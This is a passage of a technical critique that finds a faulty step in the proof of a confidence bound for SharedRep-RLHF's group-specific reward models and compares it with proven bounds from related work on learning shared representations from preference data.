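With a single group, the error vector can be taken out of the sum over comparisons because it is the same for all of them. Here Δ_{u(i)} changes from one comparison to the next, so that step is invalid. The mistake is easy to miss because the appendix defines Δ(u) under a brace inside a double sum over groups and comparisons, and the same symbol appears outside the sum in the next line. The left-hand side is one number for the whole dataset, but the right-hand side depends on the choice of group u.

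Two lines of algebra show what the step requires. The left-hand side minus the right-hand side is

(1/N) Σᵢ Vᵢ⟨zᵢ, Δ_{u(i)} − Δ_u⟩,

and for this to be zero whatever values the Vᵢ take, it must be true that

⟨zᵢ, Δ_{u(i)} − Δ_u⟩ = 0 for every comparison i.

If the pairs judged by another group v cover all d directions, the second line implies Δ_v = Δ_u. The step therefore requires all groups to have the same error vector. The terms might happen to cancel in a particular dataset, but the proof gives no reason to expect that.

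To illustrate the problem, suppose there are two groups, one feature and one comparison per group, with zᵢ = 1 both times. In each pair the responses are equally good and the annotator picks the first, so both Vᵢ are 0.5. Let the error be 0.1 for the first group and 1 for the second. The left-hand side is (0.05 + 0.5)/2 = 0.275. The right-hand side is 0.05 with the first group's error and 0.5 with the second's.

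After inequality (33), the proof treats the squared term the same way, replacing (1/N) Σᵢ ⟨zᵢ, Δ_{u(i)}⟩² with (1/N) Σᵢ ⟨zᵢ, Δ_u⟩², which is ‖Δ_u‖² in the pooled norm. In the tiny example, the original term is 0.505, and the replacement is 0.01 for the first group and 1 for the second. The proof would still hold if the replacement were never larger than the original, but when the design matrices agree, it is larger for every group whose squared error is above average, and those are the groups the lemma is supposed to help.

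If the design matrices in the running example agree and each group's squared error is d/N_u, the rate for a separate fit, then the error is about 0.045 for a large group and 0.5 for the small one. The average over all comparisons is 0.05, because the small group has only one hundredth of them. The proof replaces this 0.05 with 0.5 for the small group.

The requirement has a simple interpretation. If two groups u and v have the same error vector, then

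θ̂_u − θ̂_v = θ_u − θ_v,

so the joint fit has estimated the difference between them without any error. But these differences are the reason for giving groups their own rewards in the first place, and a small group's comparisons are the main evidence about how it differs from the others.

The step is valid when K = 1. All weights then equal one, every group has the same true and estimated reward parameter, and the lemma reduces to the ordinary bound for one reward parameter fitted to N comparisons.

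The appendix also has two smaller errors. It is missing a square root where it combines the noise bound with the rest, and its last line omits the factor γ that appears in the lemma. Both are easy to correct and have nothing to do with the groups.

### What a direct repair gives

The most obvious repair is to keep the groups' errors separate. With U groups, the error vectors can be stacked into one long vector with Ud entries. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality applies to the stacked vector, and the rest of the proof then works, but the noise now has Ud directions instead of d. For λ = 0, the result is that

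(1/N) Σᵢ ⟨zᵢ, Δ_{u(i)}⟩² ≤ C²·(Ud + log(1/α))/(γ²N).

This bound limits the squared error averaged over everybody's comparisons. In the running example, Ud/N is 500/10,000 = 0.05. The small group has a weight of only 0.01 in the average, so its own squared error could be 100 times as large as the bound. Leaving out the constants and the small logarithmic term, the repaired proof therefore gives the small group a bound of 5, which is worse than the 0.5 from fitting it alone.

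This repair doesn't use the shared directions, so it doesn't show that joint fitting is useless. With K = 3, the error vectors of ten groups cannot vary as freely as ten unrelated vectors, and a better proof would use this constraint. It would have to track B and the weights separately, which the published proof doesn't do.

### No allowance for fitting the weights

The form of the bound is suspicious in itself. Error from noise normally grows with the number of quantities estimated from the data. The joint fit in the running example estimates 170 numbers, but the bound contains only d = 50, the number of entries in one reward parameter. It does not depend on K or the number of groups, so for a fixed N, the claimed radius would stay the same if the developers raised K from 3 to 9 or split the annotators into a hundred groups, each with its own weights.

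As in the per-group derivation, the d comes from the noise vector, here (1/N) Σᵢ Vᵢzᵢ. A noise term of this size would be right for fitting one reward parameter to everyone. The proof replaces all the error vectors with one, which removes both the distinction between the joint fit and complete pooling and the noise in the weights.

For a small group, this omission matters most. Once B is known, other groups' choices contain no further information about w_u, because those choices depend on the other groups' own weights. Even a developer who knew B exactly would have to estimate the small group's two free weights from its 100 comparisons. Another million comparisons from other groups would not make those estimates more precise. A bound that holds for every group should therefore contain a term that depends on N_u.

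### Status of the published proof

The preprint is dated 3 September 2025, and a copy from mid-November was still the first version. Mukherjee and colleagues published the paper in the AAAI proceedings on 14 March 2026, and its page there showed no correction notice in June 2026. The proceedings text repeats the lemma and refers readers to the preprint for all proofs. There appears to be no later version of the preprint, no erratum and no reply from the authors on this point, although they may have discussed it somewhere less prominent, such as the code repository or the peer reviews.

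The faulty proof therefore leaves the lemma unproved for K greater than 1, but the claimed bound could still be correct.

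## Cases that show when the claimed bound holds

Although the proof of the claimed bound is faulty, the bound can still be tested on cases simple enough to solve another way. It has the same form for every K and every group size, so it should hold at extreme values of both. It holds for K = 1, when all groups share one reward, but fails for a group with no comparisons when K is 2 or more, and for small groups generally when there are as many shared directions as groups. For values of K in between, the valid part of the published proof gives a weaker bound, which limits the average error but not the small group's error.

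### One reward for everyone

With K = 1, the joint fit is complete pooling, so the lemma of Zhu and colleagues applies directly, with N in place of N_u. They also point out that a lower-bound argument from research on ranking shows that nobody could improve on this rate. So the claimed bound holds here for every group, including one that supplied no comparisons.

The effect on a small group's confidence set is easier to see with totals than with averages. Let A = NΣ be the sum of the outer products δᵢδᵢᵀ over all comparisons, and A_u = N_uΣ_u the same sum over group u's. Multiplying the claimed bound by √N gives

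‖θ̂ − θ‖_{A+NλI} ≤ C·√((d + log(1/α))/γ² + NλB_max²).

Mukherjee and colleagues set λ = 1/N when they apply the bound to trained policies, which removes N from the right-hand side. The same steps for the per-group bound, with λ = 1/N_u, give the same right-hand side and the matrix A_u + I on the left. Both confidence sets therefore have the same radius, r. Apart from γ, B_max and C, r depends mainly on the number of features, d. For example, with d = 50 and 95 per cent confidence, √(d + log(1/α)) is 7.3, while √d alone is 7.1.

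So pooling can narrow the set only through the matrix A, which is A_u plus the outer products from the other groups' comparisons. This makes vᵀAv at least vᵀA_u v for every direction v. If the two ellipsoids have the same centre, the pooled one therefore lies inside the group's own. If the other groups' pairs never differed along v, the two values are equal and the boundary along v stays at the same distance from the centre.

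Data from other groups can still help indirectly with such a direction. Suppose the small group's 100 pairs differ in both length and formality, and the longer response is usually the more formal one. The average squared difference is 1 for each feature, and the average product of the two differences is 0.9. The other 9,900 pairs differ only in length, also with an average squared difference of 1. If we leave out the small added identity matrix, the half-widths of the intervals for the two weights are as follows.

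| | Length weight | Formality weight |
|---|---|---|
| Small group alone | 0.229r | 0.229r |
| All groups pooled | 0.010r | 0.100r |

Pooling cuts the interval for formality to less than half its width, although no other group saw a pair that differed in formality. The small group's choices alone were not enough to tell whether its annotators liked long responses or formal ones. Once the other groups' comparisons determine the weight on length, the small group's comparisons give a more precise estimate of the weight on formality. Adding more pairs that differ only in length cannot reduce the half-width below 0.1r, which is what the small group's 100 comparisons would give if the length weight were known exactly.

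Zhu and colleagues describe a special case in which each response has its own feature, so the reward parameter is just a list of rewards. If responses are the nodes of a graph and comparisons are its edges, the comparisons determine all the differences in reward only if the graph is connected. For example, if the small group compared only A with B and C with D, its data don't determine whether A or C has the higher reward. Another group's comparisons of B with C help indirectly by connecting the two pairs.

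This works because everybody has the same reward. If the groups disagree, the comparisons of B with C reflect the other group's taste, and a fit with K = 1 gives an increasingly precise estimate of a compromise between the groups.

### A group with no comparisons

Now let K = 2 and suppose group u supplied no comparisons. A group's weights affect the joint loss only through that group's own comparisons, so the loss is the same for every permitted w_u. In the network that Mukherjee and colleagues use, the group's output neuron would receive no gradient, so its weights would stay at their random starting values, apart from any weight decay.

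The lemma still covers this group, because it applies to every group and sets no minimum for N_u. Two hypothetical populations show that no estimation method could achieve the claimed bound. In both, the columns of B are (−1, 0) and (0.5, 1), as in the earlier example with length and formality. The populations differ only in group u, which puts all its weight on the first column in one population and on the second column in the other.

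Any dataset is equally probable under both populations, so the data cannot distinguish them. If the pooled design matrix is the identity, the two possible parameters for group u are √(1.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.80 apart, and by the triangle inequality every estimate is at least 0.90 from one of them. In at least one of the populations, the error is therefore 0.90 or more with probability at least 1/2. This is true however many comparisons the other groups supply, and even if the developers know B exactly.

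With λ = 1/N, the claimed radius goes to zero as N grows, so it eventually falls below 0.90. From then on, the supposed 95 per cent confidence set would miss the truth at least half the time in one of the two populations. Keeping λ fixed would avoid the contradiction, since the radius could then never fall below C·√λ·B_max. But the error bound would then stop shrinking as the dataset grows, and that shrinking was the reason for pooling.

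The lemma can fail even when every group has made at least one comparison. Suppose group u judges a single pair, in which the first response is one unit longer than the second and equally formal. The group chooses the first response with probability 0.27 in one population and 0.62 in the other. That one choice is weak evidence of which population produced the data, and a standard argument for telling two hypotheses apart shows that in at least one population the error is still 0.90 or more in at least 32 per cent of datasets. More comparisons from group u would lower this percentage, but more from other groups would not.

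The other groups provide some information about an empty group. With K = 2, all reward parameters lie on one line, and two groups with different rewards determine that line if their parameters are known precisely. With K = 3, the parameters lie on a plane, which the other groups determine if they vary enough. In the running example, knowing the plane reduces the unknown part of the empty group's parameter from 50 dimensions to two.

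However, they cannot show where in the plane the group without data lies. They cannot even confine it to a particular triangle, because the columns of B are not unique, and moving the columns further apart makes more rewards possible for that group. Only the norm limit restricts how far away it can be.

### As many shared directions as groups

Suppose next that every group has some comparisons and K is at least the number of groups, U. The joint model can then represent any reward parameters θ₁, …, θ_U with norms of at most B_max by making θ_u the uth column of B and giving group u a weight of 1 on that column and 0 on all others. Every reward parameter that the joint model produces also has norm at most B_max, so the joint model allows exactly the same combinations of rewards as U separate models.

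Let ℓ_u be the average loss over group u's comparisons. The joint loss can then be written as

ℒ = (N₁/N)·ℓ₁(θ₁) + … + (N_U/N)·ℓ_U(θ_U),

and each term has a parameter of its own that can be chosen freely. Minimising the sum means minimising each term separately. The factor N_u/N changes how much a group contributes to the total, but not where its own term is smallest. The joint estimate for group u is therefore the norm-limited estimate from its N_u comparisons alone. If that estimate is not unique, the joint fit has the same set of solutions.

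When K ≥ U, the lemma therefore makes a false claim about separate fits. One counterexample has two groups, K = 2 and one feature. The small group has weak preferences and judges 100 pairs whose responses differ by one unit in that feature. Its estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.2, however many comparisons the other group supplies. The error exceeds 0.1 in roughly 60 per cent of datasets, but the claimed radius falls below 0.1 once the other group is large enough.

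The same holds if the two groups have identical rewards. The estimator has a column for each group and no constraint that makes the columns equal, so it fits each column to its own group's noise. The exact minimiser therefore gives the same reward estimates as MaxMin-RLHF whenever K ≥ U, not only when the groups have no traits in common, which is the case Mukherjee and colleagues mention.

The paper's main results all come from experiments with two groups, with K = 2 or K = 16, so the assumption of shared directions rules out no pair of rewards that separate fits would allow. If the method did better in these experiments, the reason must be something other than that assumption narrowing the possible rewards, such as how gradient descent trains the extra layer.

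The restriction also tightens only gradually as K falls below U. Ten separate reward parameters with 50 features each have 500 free numbers in total. After allowing for the different choices of B and weights that give the same rewards, a joint fit has 458 free numbers with K = 9 and 164 with K = 3.

### Fewer shared directions than groups

When K is smaller than U, a different argument can complete the sound part of the published proof. That part is one inequality, which relates the squared errors of all groups, summed over the comparisons, to the noise in the annotators' choices. The aim is to use the shared directions without assuming that every group has the same error vector Δ_u.

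Suppose for the moment that all groups have the same design matrix Σ. The quantity to bound is the average squared error, in which each group counts in proportion to its data:

S = (N₁/N)·‖Δ₁‖²_Σ + … + (N_U/N)·‖Δ_U‖²_Σ.

Put the errors into a matrix M with d rows and U columns, where the column for group u is √N_u·Σ^(1/2)Δ_u. The squares of its entries add up to NS. Put the noise into a matrix Γ of the same shape, where the column for group u is Σ^(−1/2)g_u/√N_u and g_u is the sum of Vᵢzᵢ over the group's comparisons. With this scaling, every entry of Γ has mean zero and variance at most 1/4, whatever the size of the group. The inequality becomes

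(γ/2)·NS ≤ ⟨Γ, M⟩,

where ⟨Γ, M⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries.

The shared directions limit the rank of M to at most 2K − 1. Each estimated parameter combines the K columns of B̂, and each true parameter combines the K columns of B, so every error vector is a combination of the same 2K vectors. Both sets of weights sum to one, so the error vectors span at most 2K − 1 dimensions. For K = 1, all groups have the same error, as the published proof assumed. For larger K, the errors can differ.

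A matrix of low rank can match only part of the noise. The singular values of Γ measure how strongly it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions, and their squares add up to the sum of its squared entries. If T² is the sum of the 2K − 1 largest squares, then ⟨Γ, M⟩ is at most T·√(NS). The largest singular value of a noise matrix of this size is typically no more than about (√d + √U)/2, so T² is at most of order K(d + U), and a tail inequality adds log(1/α). Solving for S shows that, with probability at least 1 − α,

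S ≤ C²·(K(d + U) + log(1/α))/(γ²N).

K·d reflects the error from estimating the shared directions, and K·U reflects the error from estimating every group's weights. Unlike the claimed bound, this one correctly gets worse as developers add shared directions or groups.

If the groups' design matrices differ, a longer argument gives a bound of the same order up to a logarithmic factor, but it measures each group's error with that group's own matrix Σ_u. The bound therefore limits errors only on the kinds of pairs that each group judged. It doesn't cover directions that the small group's annotators never saw, where Mukherjee and colleagues expected the main advantage.

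In the running example with K = 3, the average bound before constants is 3 × 60/10,000 = 0.018, compared with 0.05 for errors that can vary freely from group to group. Γ has ten singular values, M can have rank five, and the five largest singular values account for roughly 70 per cent of the noise. With the proof's constants included, the bound for K = 3 is therefore only about 30 per cent lower than the one without shared directions. The saving would be larger with more groups and the same K.

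With an overall average error of 0.018, pooling still helps the nine large groups taken together. They supplied 99 per cent of the comparisons, so their own average error cannot be much higher than 0.018, whereas separate fits would give each of them about 0.045. The small group has a weight of only 0.01 in the average, so the bound implies only that its error is at most 0.018/0.01 = 1.8, which is higher than the 0.5 from fitting it alone.

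Collecting more data from the other groups does not improve this figure. Turning the average into a bound for one group means multiplying it by N/N_u, and

(N/N_u) · K(d + U)/N = K(d + U)/N_u.

N cancels out, and the result is larger than d/N_u, the rate for a separate fit, for any group size. The next table keeps the small group at 100 comparisons while the other nine grow. Its entries are squared errors, calculated with K = 3 and without constants or logarithmic terms.

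| N | Claimed for the small group | Average over all comparisons | Implied for the small group | Small group fitted alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.018 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0018 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00005 | 0.00018 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

The figure of 1.8 is the largest error that the average bound allows for the small group, not a prediction that joint fitting makes things worse. The bound is also consistent with joint fitting giving the small group no benefit. If the group's squared error stayed at 0.5, it would add 0.005 to the average, well within the permitted 0.018. That could happen if the small group were the only one with any weight on the third column.

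A better result for the small group therefore requires an assumption that connects its reward to what can be learned from the other groups' data. Du, Hu and colleagues (2021) reached the same conclusion in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* for a closely related problem, linear regression in which a learner estimates shared directions from many source tasks and then uses them for a target task with few samples. They point out that low error on the source tasks does not guarantee that the directions will be useful for the target.

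Earlier theory linked the tasks by assuming they were all random draws from a common distribution. Du and colleagues cite a counterexample by Maurer and coauthors showing that this assumption is too weak. In the example, the error on the target task depends on the number of source tasks, and even unlimited samples from each source task do not remove it. If annotator groups were random draws in the same sense, unlimited comparisons from nine large groups could still leave reward-model error for the tenth.

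Du and colleagues place two conditions on the tasks in the data instead of assuming that tasks are drawn at random. First, in every source task, or at least a constant fraction of them, the inputs must vary in each direction at least c times as much as the target's inputs do, for some positive constant c. The part of the target's error that comes from the shared directions then grows in proportion to 1/c. For preference data, this means that the other groups must have judged pairs that differ in the same ways as the small group's pairs. The second condition, diversity, requires the source tasks' weights to cover all K shared directions about evenly.

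## Which part of the error shrinks with the whole dataset

Under conditions like these, a proof can bound the error for one small group instead of the average error over all groups. The bound has two parts because the developers must learn both the shared directions B, which affect every group's comparisons, and the small group's own K weights.

### Fitting in two stages

Suppose the developers first estimate B from all groups' comparisons, then freeze the estimate B̂ and fit only the small group's K weights to its own N_u comparisons. Most of the theory assumes that the columns of B are perpendicular and have length 1, and that the weights can be any real numbers. With K = 3, each group then has three free weights, one more than in SharedRep-RLHF, where the weights must sum to one.

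To keep the algebra short, let every group's design matrix be the identity, so that the squared error is the ordinary squared distance between the estimate and θ_u. Let P̂ = B̂B̂ᵀ be the projection onto the subspace that the columns of B̂ span. The point P̂θ_u is then the closest that the second stage can get to θ_u. The estimate B̂ŵ_u lies in the same subspace, so Pythagoras's theorem gives

‖B̂ŵ_u − θ_u‖² = ‖θ_u − P̂θ_u‖² + ‖B̂ŵ_u − P̂θ_u‖².

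The term ‖θ_u − P̂θ_u‖² is the error from learning B. It is the squared distance from the group's true parameter to the estimated subspace, and the second stage cannot reduce it. The other term is the error from learning the weights, which determine the group's position within the subspace.

If B̂ is exact, the second stage is an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit with K features instead of d. The bound of Zhu and colleagues applies with K in place of d, giving a squared error of order K/N_u. The lower bound of Li and Xu also applies, so no other estimator could do much better with the same comparisons. In the running example, the squared error from estimating the weights is 3/100 = 0.03, compared with 50/100 = 0.5 for fitting the group alone.

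A finite estimate is also far more likely to exist when there are fewer features. With 50 features, 100 coin-toss judgements are separated half the time. With three features, Cover's formula puts that probability below one in 10²⁶, and even ten judgements are separated only 9 per cent of the time. Strong preferences make separation more likely.

If B̂ is slightly wrong, the logistic fit shifts within the subspace to compensate for the part of θ_u that the subspace cannot represent. This shift is limited because the curvature of each comparison lies between γ and 1/4. With unlimited comparisons from the group, the squared distance from the fit to θ_u is at most 1/(4γ) times the squared distance from θ_u to the subspace. For reward gaps of up to 2, that factor is about 2.4.

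The two-stage view also shows when pooling helps in directions that the small group never saw, as Mukherjee and colleagues expect. Suppose there is one shared direction, with components of 0.6 on length and 0.8 on formality, and the small group judged only pairs that differ in length. If the group's weight on the shared direction is w, its weight on length is 0.6w and its weight on formality is 0.8w, so estimating the first from its choices also gives the second. If the standard error for length is 0.1, the one for formality is about 0.13. In a separate fit, only the norm limit would constrain the formality weight. Pooling helps in this way whenever BᵀΣ_uB is invertible, which means that the group's pairs differ along every combination of the shared directions. But the inference about formality depends entirely on the model, because none of the group's own comparisons test it.

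### How diversity enters

The cost of learning B depends on what the other groups' rewards have in common with the small group's. The starting point is the bound on S, the joint fit's squared error averaged over all comparisons, which is of order K(d+U)/N. Every group's estimate lies in the span of B̂, so a group's error is at least the distance from its true parameter to that span. Therefore

Σ_v (N_v/N)·‖θ_v − P̂θ_v‖² ≤ S.

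So the estimated subspace must pass close to the parameters of the groups that supply most of the data. Whether it also passes close to θ_u depends on whether those groups use the directions that group u uses. The diversity matrix summarises this:

D = Σ_v (N_v/N)·w_v w_vᵀ.

For a unit vector e with K entries, eᵀDe is the groups' average squared weight along e, with each group counted in proportion to its data. Since θ_u − P̂θ_u = (I − P̂)B w_u is linear in w_u, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

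‖θ_u − P̂θ_u‖² ≤ (w_uᵀD⁻¹w_u)·S.

The factor in brackets measures how unusual the group's weights are. Its average over all comparisons is K, so for a group with typical weights the error from learning B is at most K times the average bound. The factor is largest, at N/N_u, when group u is the only one with any weight on some direction. In the running example that value is 100, and the bound returns to 100 × 0.018 = 1.8, as the average bound alone implies.

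Most papers summarise D by its smallest eigenvalue, λ_K. If every weight vector has length 1, the eigenvalues sum to 1, so λ_K is at most 1/K. It is convenient to define

ν = Kλ_K,

which is 1 when the groups cover all K directions evenly and 0 when no group uses one of them. The product Nλ_K acts as an effective number of comparisons about the worst-covered direction. With N = 10,000 and K = 3, it is 3,333 at ν = 1 and 333 at ν = 0.1.

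A dominant group lowers diversity. If one group supplies a share p of the comparisons, the remaining groups have to cover the other K − 1 directions with a share of 1 − p, so λ_K is at most (1 − p)/(K − 1). With p = 0.9 and K = 3, ν is at most 0.15, however much the minority groups differ from each other.

Agreement between groups also lowers ν. If K = 3 and every group's parameter lies 15 degrees away from one common direction, with the groups spread evenly around it, ν is 0.1. This does little harm to a small group that fits the pattern, because its factor w_uᵀD⁻¹w_u is still 3. The factor is about 30 for a group whose weight lies entirely on one of the two rare directions. Low diversity is therefore mainly a problem for groups that differ from the others in an unusual way.

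### Theorems for linear regression

The sharpest theorems concern linear regression, where each observation is a number with noise instead of a choice. Du and colleagues analyse the two-stage procedure with least squares in both stages. They assume equally large source groups and keep the target group out of the first stage. With N_v for the size of each source group, N for their total and σ² for the noise variance, their bound on the target's expected squared prediction error is, up to a constant,

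σ²·( Kd·log(κN_v)/(cN) + (K + log(1/α))/N_u ).

Here c is the same coverage constant as before, and κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue among the groups' design matrices. Besides coverage and diversity, the theorem requires

- at least 2K source groups and at least 2K features,
- far more than d observations in every source group,
- far more than K observations in the target group, but no more than cN_v,
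- target weights drawn at random from a distribution that does not favour any direction.

The running example roughly satisfies the size requirements, with 1,100 comparisons per large group for 50 features and 100 comparisons for three weights. It would be far too small if it used all 4,096 features of a typical language model. Even PRISM's largest ethnic group, with an estimated 18,400 comparisons, would have only 4.5 per feature.

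The assumption of random target weights fits annotator groups poorly, because developers usually care about a particular group. For a fixed target, Du and colleagues prove a weaker bound in which the error from learning B is K²d/N + K²/N_v, leaving out c and the logarithm. With U equal groups, N_v is N/U, so this error is K²(d+U)/N, the same as the argument with D gives for even coverage.

The method in *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* (Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan, 2020) has squared error of order K²d/N + K/N_u, up to logarithmic factors. N only has to be large in total, so the method can estimate B even when no single source group has enough data to estimate its own parameter. It multiplies the outer product of each input x with itself by the square of its outcome y, averages the results and takes the top K eigenvectors. Large outcomes tend to come from inputs that lie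 along the shared directions, so those directions stand out in the average.

This method doesn't work for comparisons. If the outcome is coded as +1 or −1, its square is always 1, so the average contains only the design matrix. In the same paper, Tripuraneni and colleagues also prove that every local minimum of a regularised squared loss in B and the weights is close to the true subspace. This is encouraging for SharedRep-RLHF, because getting stuck in a local minimum would do little harm. The proof assumes that each observation is equally likely to come from any group, so it doesn't directly cover a dataset with small minorities.

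*Learning with Shared Representations* (Niu, Su and colleagues, 2024) allows groups with as few as two observations. The method splits each group's data in half, averages the products yx within each half, and takes the outer product of the two averages. It then sums each group's matrix across groups with weights N_v and takes the top K singular vectors of the sum. Because the halves are independent, their noise cancels on average.

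For comparisons, yx is the feature difference δ. If the feature differences are normally distributed with the identity as their design matrix, the expected value of δ points along θ_u, so the method still works. Niu and colleagues extend their bound to logistic regression with features of this kind.

The bound concerns the largest angle Θ between the estimated and the true subspace. With high probability and up to logarithmic factors,

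sin²Θ ≤ C·( dλ₁/(Nλ_K²) + Ud/(N²λ_K²) ),

where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of D. If the groups cover all directions about evenly, this becomes Kd/N + K²dU/N². For a group with weights of length 1, the cost of learning B is at most sin²Θ. Niu and colleagues have therefore removed the extra factor K from the earlier bounds for fixed targets.

The term with U stays small unless the groups are tiny. It equals Kd/N when U = N/K, so that the average group has only K observations. In the running example, this would take 3,333 groups of three comparisons each. Niu and colleagues conclude that, for a fixed total number of observations, it is better to sample fewer people with plenty of data each than many people with very little. For K = 3, this term is modest even if every annotator is a separate group. With 19 comparisons per annotator, the median in PRISM, it would be about 0.0024, compared with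 0.015 for Kd/N.

Niu and colleagues assume that the products of each group's design matrix and parameter lie in a common subspace, while SharedRep-RLHF assumes this of the parameters themselves. The two assumptions are equivalent if all groups have the same design matrix, but differ when groups judge different kinds of pairs.

### Limits on any method

Upper bounds show what a method achieves, but a better method might do more. A minimax lower bound rules this out by giving an error that every method must make on at least one problem of the given type. Tripuraneni and colleagues proved the first such bound for estimating shared directions. In terms of sin²Θ, it is of order 1/(Nλ_K) + Kd/N. They obtained its dependence on λ_K from two populations that are hard to tell apart. Niu and colleagues used many such populations instead, with directions spread over a d-dimensional sphere, and raised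 the bound to

d/(Nλ_K) + Ud/(N²λ_K²).

In the term d/(Nλ_K), d is the number of entries in one direction, and Nλ_K is the effective number of comparisons about the worst-covered direction. When coverage is even, this lower bound matches their upper bound up to constants and logarithms. Otherwise the upper bound is larger by a factor of up to λ₁/λ_K, and the exact rate is unknown.

More data from other groups can reduce the error from learning B, but only at the rate 1/(Nλ_K), and the error from learning the weights stays at K/N_u.

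### Theorems for choices and preferences

*On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) extends the two-stage analysis to general losses, including logistic regression. It defines diversity in terms of loss instead of eigenvalues. The training tasks are diverse if, for every wrong candidate for the shared part, the extra loss on the worst possible new task is at most 1/ν̃ times the average extra loss on the training tasks, plus a small allowance. For linear rewards and equal groups, this reduces to a condition on the smallest eigenvalue of D, so ν̃ is proportional to λ_K, not to ν.

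In the logistic case, U training groups have N_v comparisons each and N in total. Up to logarithms, the excess loss for a new group is at most of order

(1/ν̃)·( √(K²d/N) + √(K/N_v) ) + √(K/N_u).

The conditions are much like those of Du and colleagues. Features must be bounded and have the same distribution in every group. Each training group needs more than a constant multiple of d + log U comparisons, and the new group needs more than a constant multiple of K.

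The square roots make this guarantee weak. Near the true parameter, excess loss is proportional to squared error, so one would hope for a term of K/N_u instead of √(K/N_u). In the running example, with constants left out and ν̃ at its largest possible value of 1/3, the pooled bound is about 0.97. Fitting the small group alone gives a bound of √(50/100), about 0.71, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any gain from pooling. With a million comparisons in total, the pooled bound falls to about 0.25, but data from other groups can't bring it below 0.17 while the small group has only 100 comparisons.

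The same framework covers shared parts more complicated than a matrix, such as a deep network that developers train on all groups. The error from fitting B is then replaced by an error that depends on a measure of the network's complexity. The new group still has to fit its own output weights, and the error from that step depends only on its own data. This is closer to training all the layers of a reward model, although the paper's theorem for networks covers regression, not choices.

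Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, give a theorem specifically for comparisons. They published it eighteen months before the SharedRep-RLHF preprint, and their reward model is nearly the same: Bradley-Terry choices, linear rewards and parameters of the form B w_u, all fitted jointly by maximum likelihood. There are U groups with n comparisons each, so N = Un. With probability at least 1 − α, every group satisfies

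‖θ̂_u − θ_u‖²_{Σ_u} ≤ C·( K²/n + (dK²·log d + K·log(U/α))/N ).

The proof follows the argument above. It first bounds the total squared error of all groups. From that bound, it derives error bounds for B and the individual weights using the Davis-Kahan theorem, a standard result about how far eigenvectors turn when a matrix changes slightly.

This bound includes a term, K²/n, that doesn't shrink when more groups join, unlike the bound in SharedRep-RLHF. It also measures the error with the group's own design matrix. The choice of matrix matters less than it might, because Zhong and colleagues assume that every group judges pairs from the same distribution and that this distribution covers all d directions.

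Ten groups are too few for the theorem to guarantee an improvement when K = 3. If each had 1,000 comparisons, the bound would be about 0.19, ignoring constants, compared with 50/1,000 = 0.05 for a separate fit. With 200 such groups, the bound would be about 0.018. Zhong and colleagues' condition for an improvement is that K² is much smaller than both U and d.

The theorem also requires n to be much larger than d + log(U/α), so it excludes groups that have only a few comparisons per feature. Because all groups have the same size, n measures both the small group's own data and the other groups' data. The term K²/n has the same form as K²/N_v in Du and colleagues' bound for a fixed target, where that term comes from the source groups. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that a small group needs its own data, but the argument with a known B does.

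Zhong and colleagues also prove a lower bound for policies meant to maximise Nash welfare, the product of the groups' rewards above a minimum. In the worst case, any policy falls short of the best one by at least a constant times AU√(K/n), where A limits how poorly the data cover the relevant responses. If the confidence radius shrank as 1/√N, the argument for their upper bound would give a shortfall of order AU√(d/N). That would be smaller than the lower bound allows once the number of groups is well above d/K (about 17 for d = 50 and K = 3).

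The next table compares the results for a single group, given as squared errors under even coverage, without constants or logarithms. The last column uses the running example and ignores whether N includes the small group's 100 comparisons, which makes little difference.

| Result | Cost of learning B | Cost of the weights | Small group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, random target | Kd/N | K/N_u | 0.045 |
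| Du and colleagues, fixed target | K²(d+U)/N | K/N_u | 0.084 |
| Tripuraneni and colleagues, *Provable Meta-Learning* | K²d/N | K/N_u | 0.075 |
| Niu and colleagues | Kd/N + K²dU/N² | K/N_u | 0.045 |
| Zhong and colleagues | K²d/N | K²/n | equal groups only |
| Mukherjee and colleagues, claimed | d/N | none | 0.005 |

All the proven bounds have a term that depends on the size of individual groups. The totals of these bounds differ by less than a factor of two, while the claimed bound is at most one-ninth of the smallest.

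### How much a small group gains

None of these theorems covers unequal groups, general features and a joint fit to comparisons all at once. A simple formula with the structure they share is

K/N_u + K(d+U)/(νN).

The formula adds the error due to the weights to the average bound divided by diversity. Its dependence on d and ν matches the lower bound of Niu and colleagues, since d/(Nλ_K) equals Kd/(νN). It gives only a rate, but it is useful for comparing cases. Fitting the small group alone gives d/N_u = 0.5, and the table shows the joint fit with K = 3.

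| Case | Cost of learning B | Cost of the weights | Total | Width of the confidence set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ν = 1 | 0.018 | 0.03 | 0.048 | 3.2 times narrower |
| ν = 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 1.5 times narrower |
| ν = 0.03 | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.63 | no gain |
| Unlimited data from others, ν fixed | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 4.1 times narrower |

Even with perfect diversity, the set is about three times narrower, not the ten times that the claimed bound implies. The gain cannot exceed √(d/K), however large the dataset is. Pooling is most useful when the reward has many features and the groups share only a few directions. With K = 9 instead of 3, the total at ν = 1 would rise to 0.144 and the gain would fall to about 1.9 times.

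At ν = 1, the small group would need about 1,040 comparisons (50/0.048) to do equally well alone. Pooling therefore helps as much as collecting about 940 more comparisons from the small group, which supplied only 100. The claimed bound puts this figure at 9,900.

The formula also shows that, once B is reasonably accurate, collecting another comparison from the small group reduces the total error far more than collecting one from any other group. Starting from ν = 1, doubling the other groups' data from 9,900 to 19,800 comparisons lowers the total from 0.048 to 0.039. Collecting 100 more comparisons from the small group instead lowers it to 0.033.

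Large groups benefit less. A group with 1,100 comparisons goes from 0.045 alone to 0.021 with pooling, so its set becomes about 1.5 times narrower. Niu and colleagues find that a group gains only if it has far fewer than N/K comparisons (again assuming that groups aren't tiny). A group that supplies most of the data therefore has little to gain from joining, although the others need its comparisons to estimate B.

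### A value that only the small group holds

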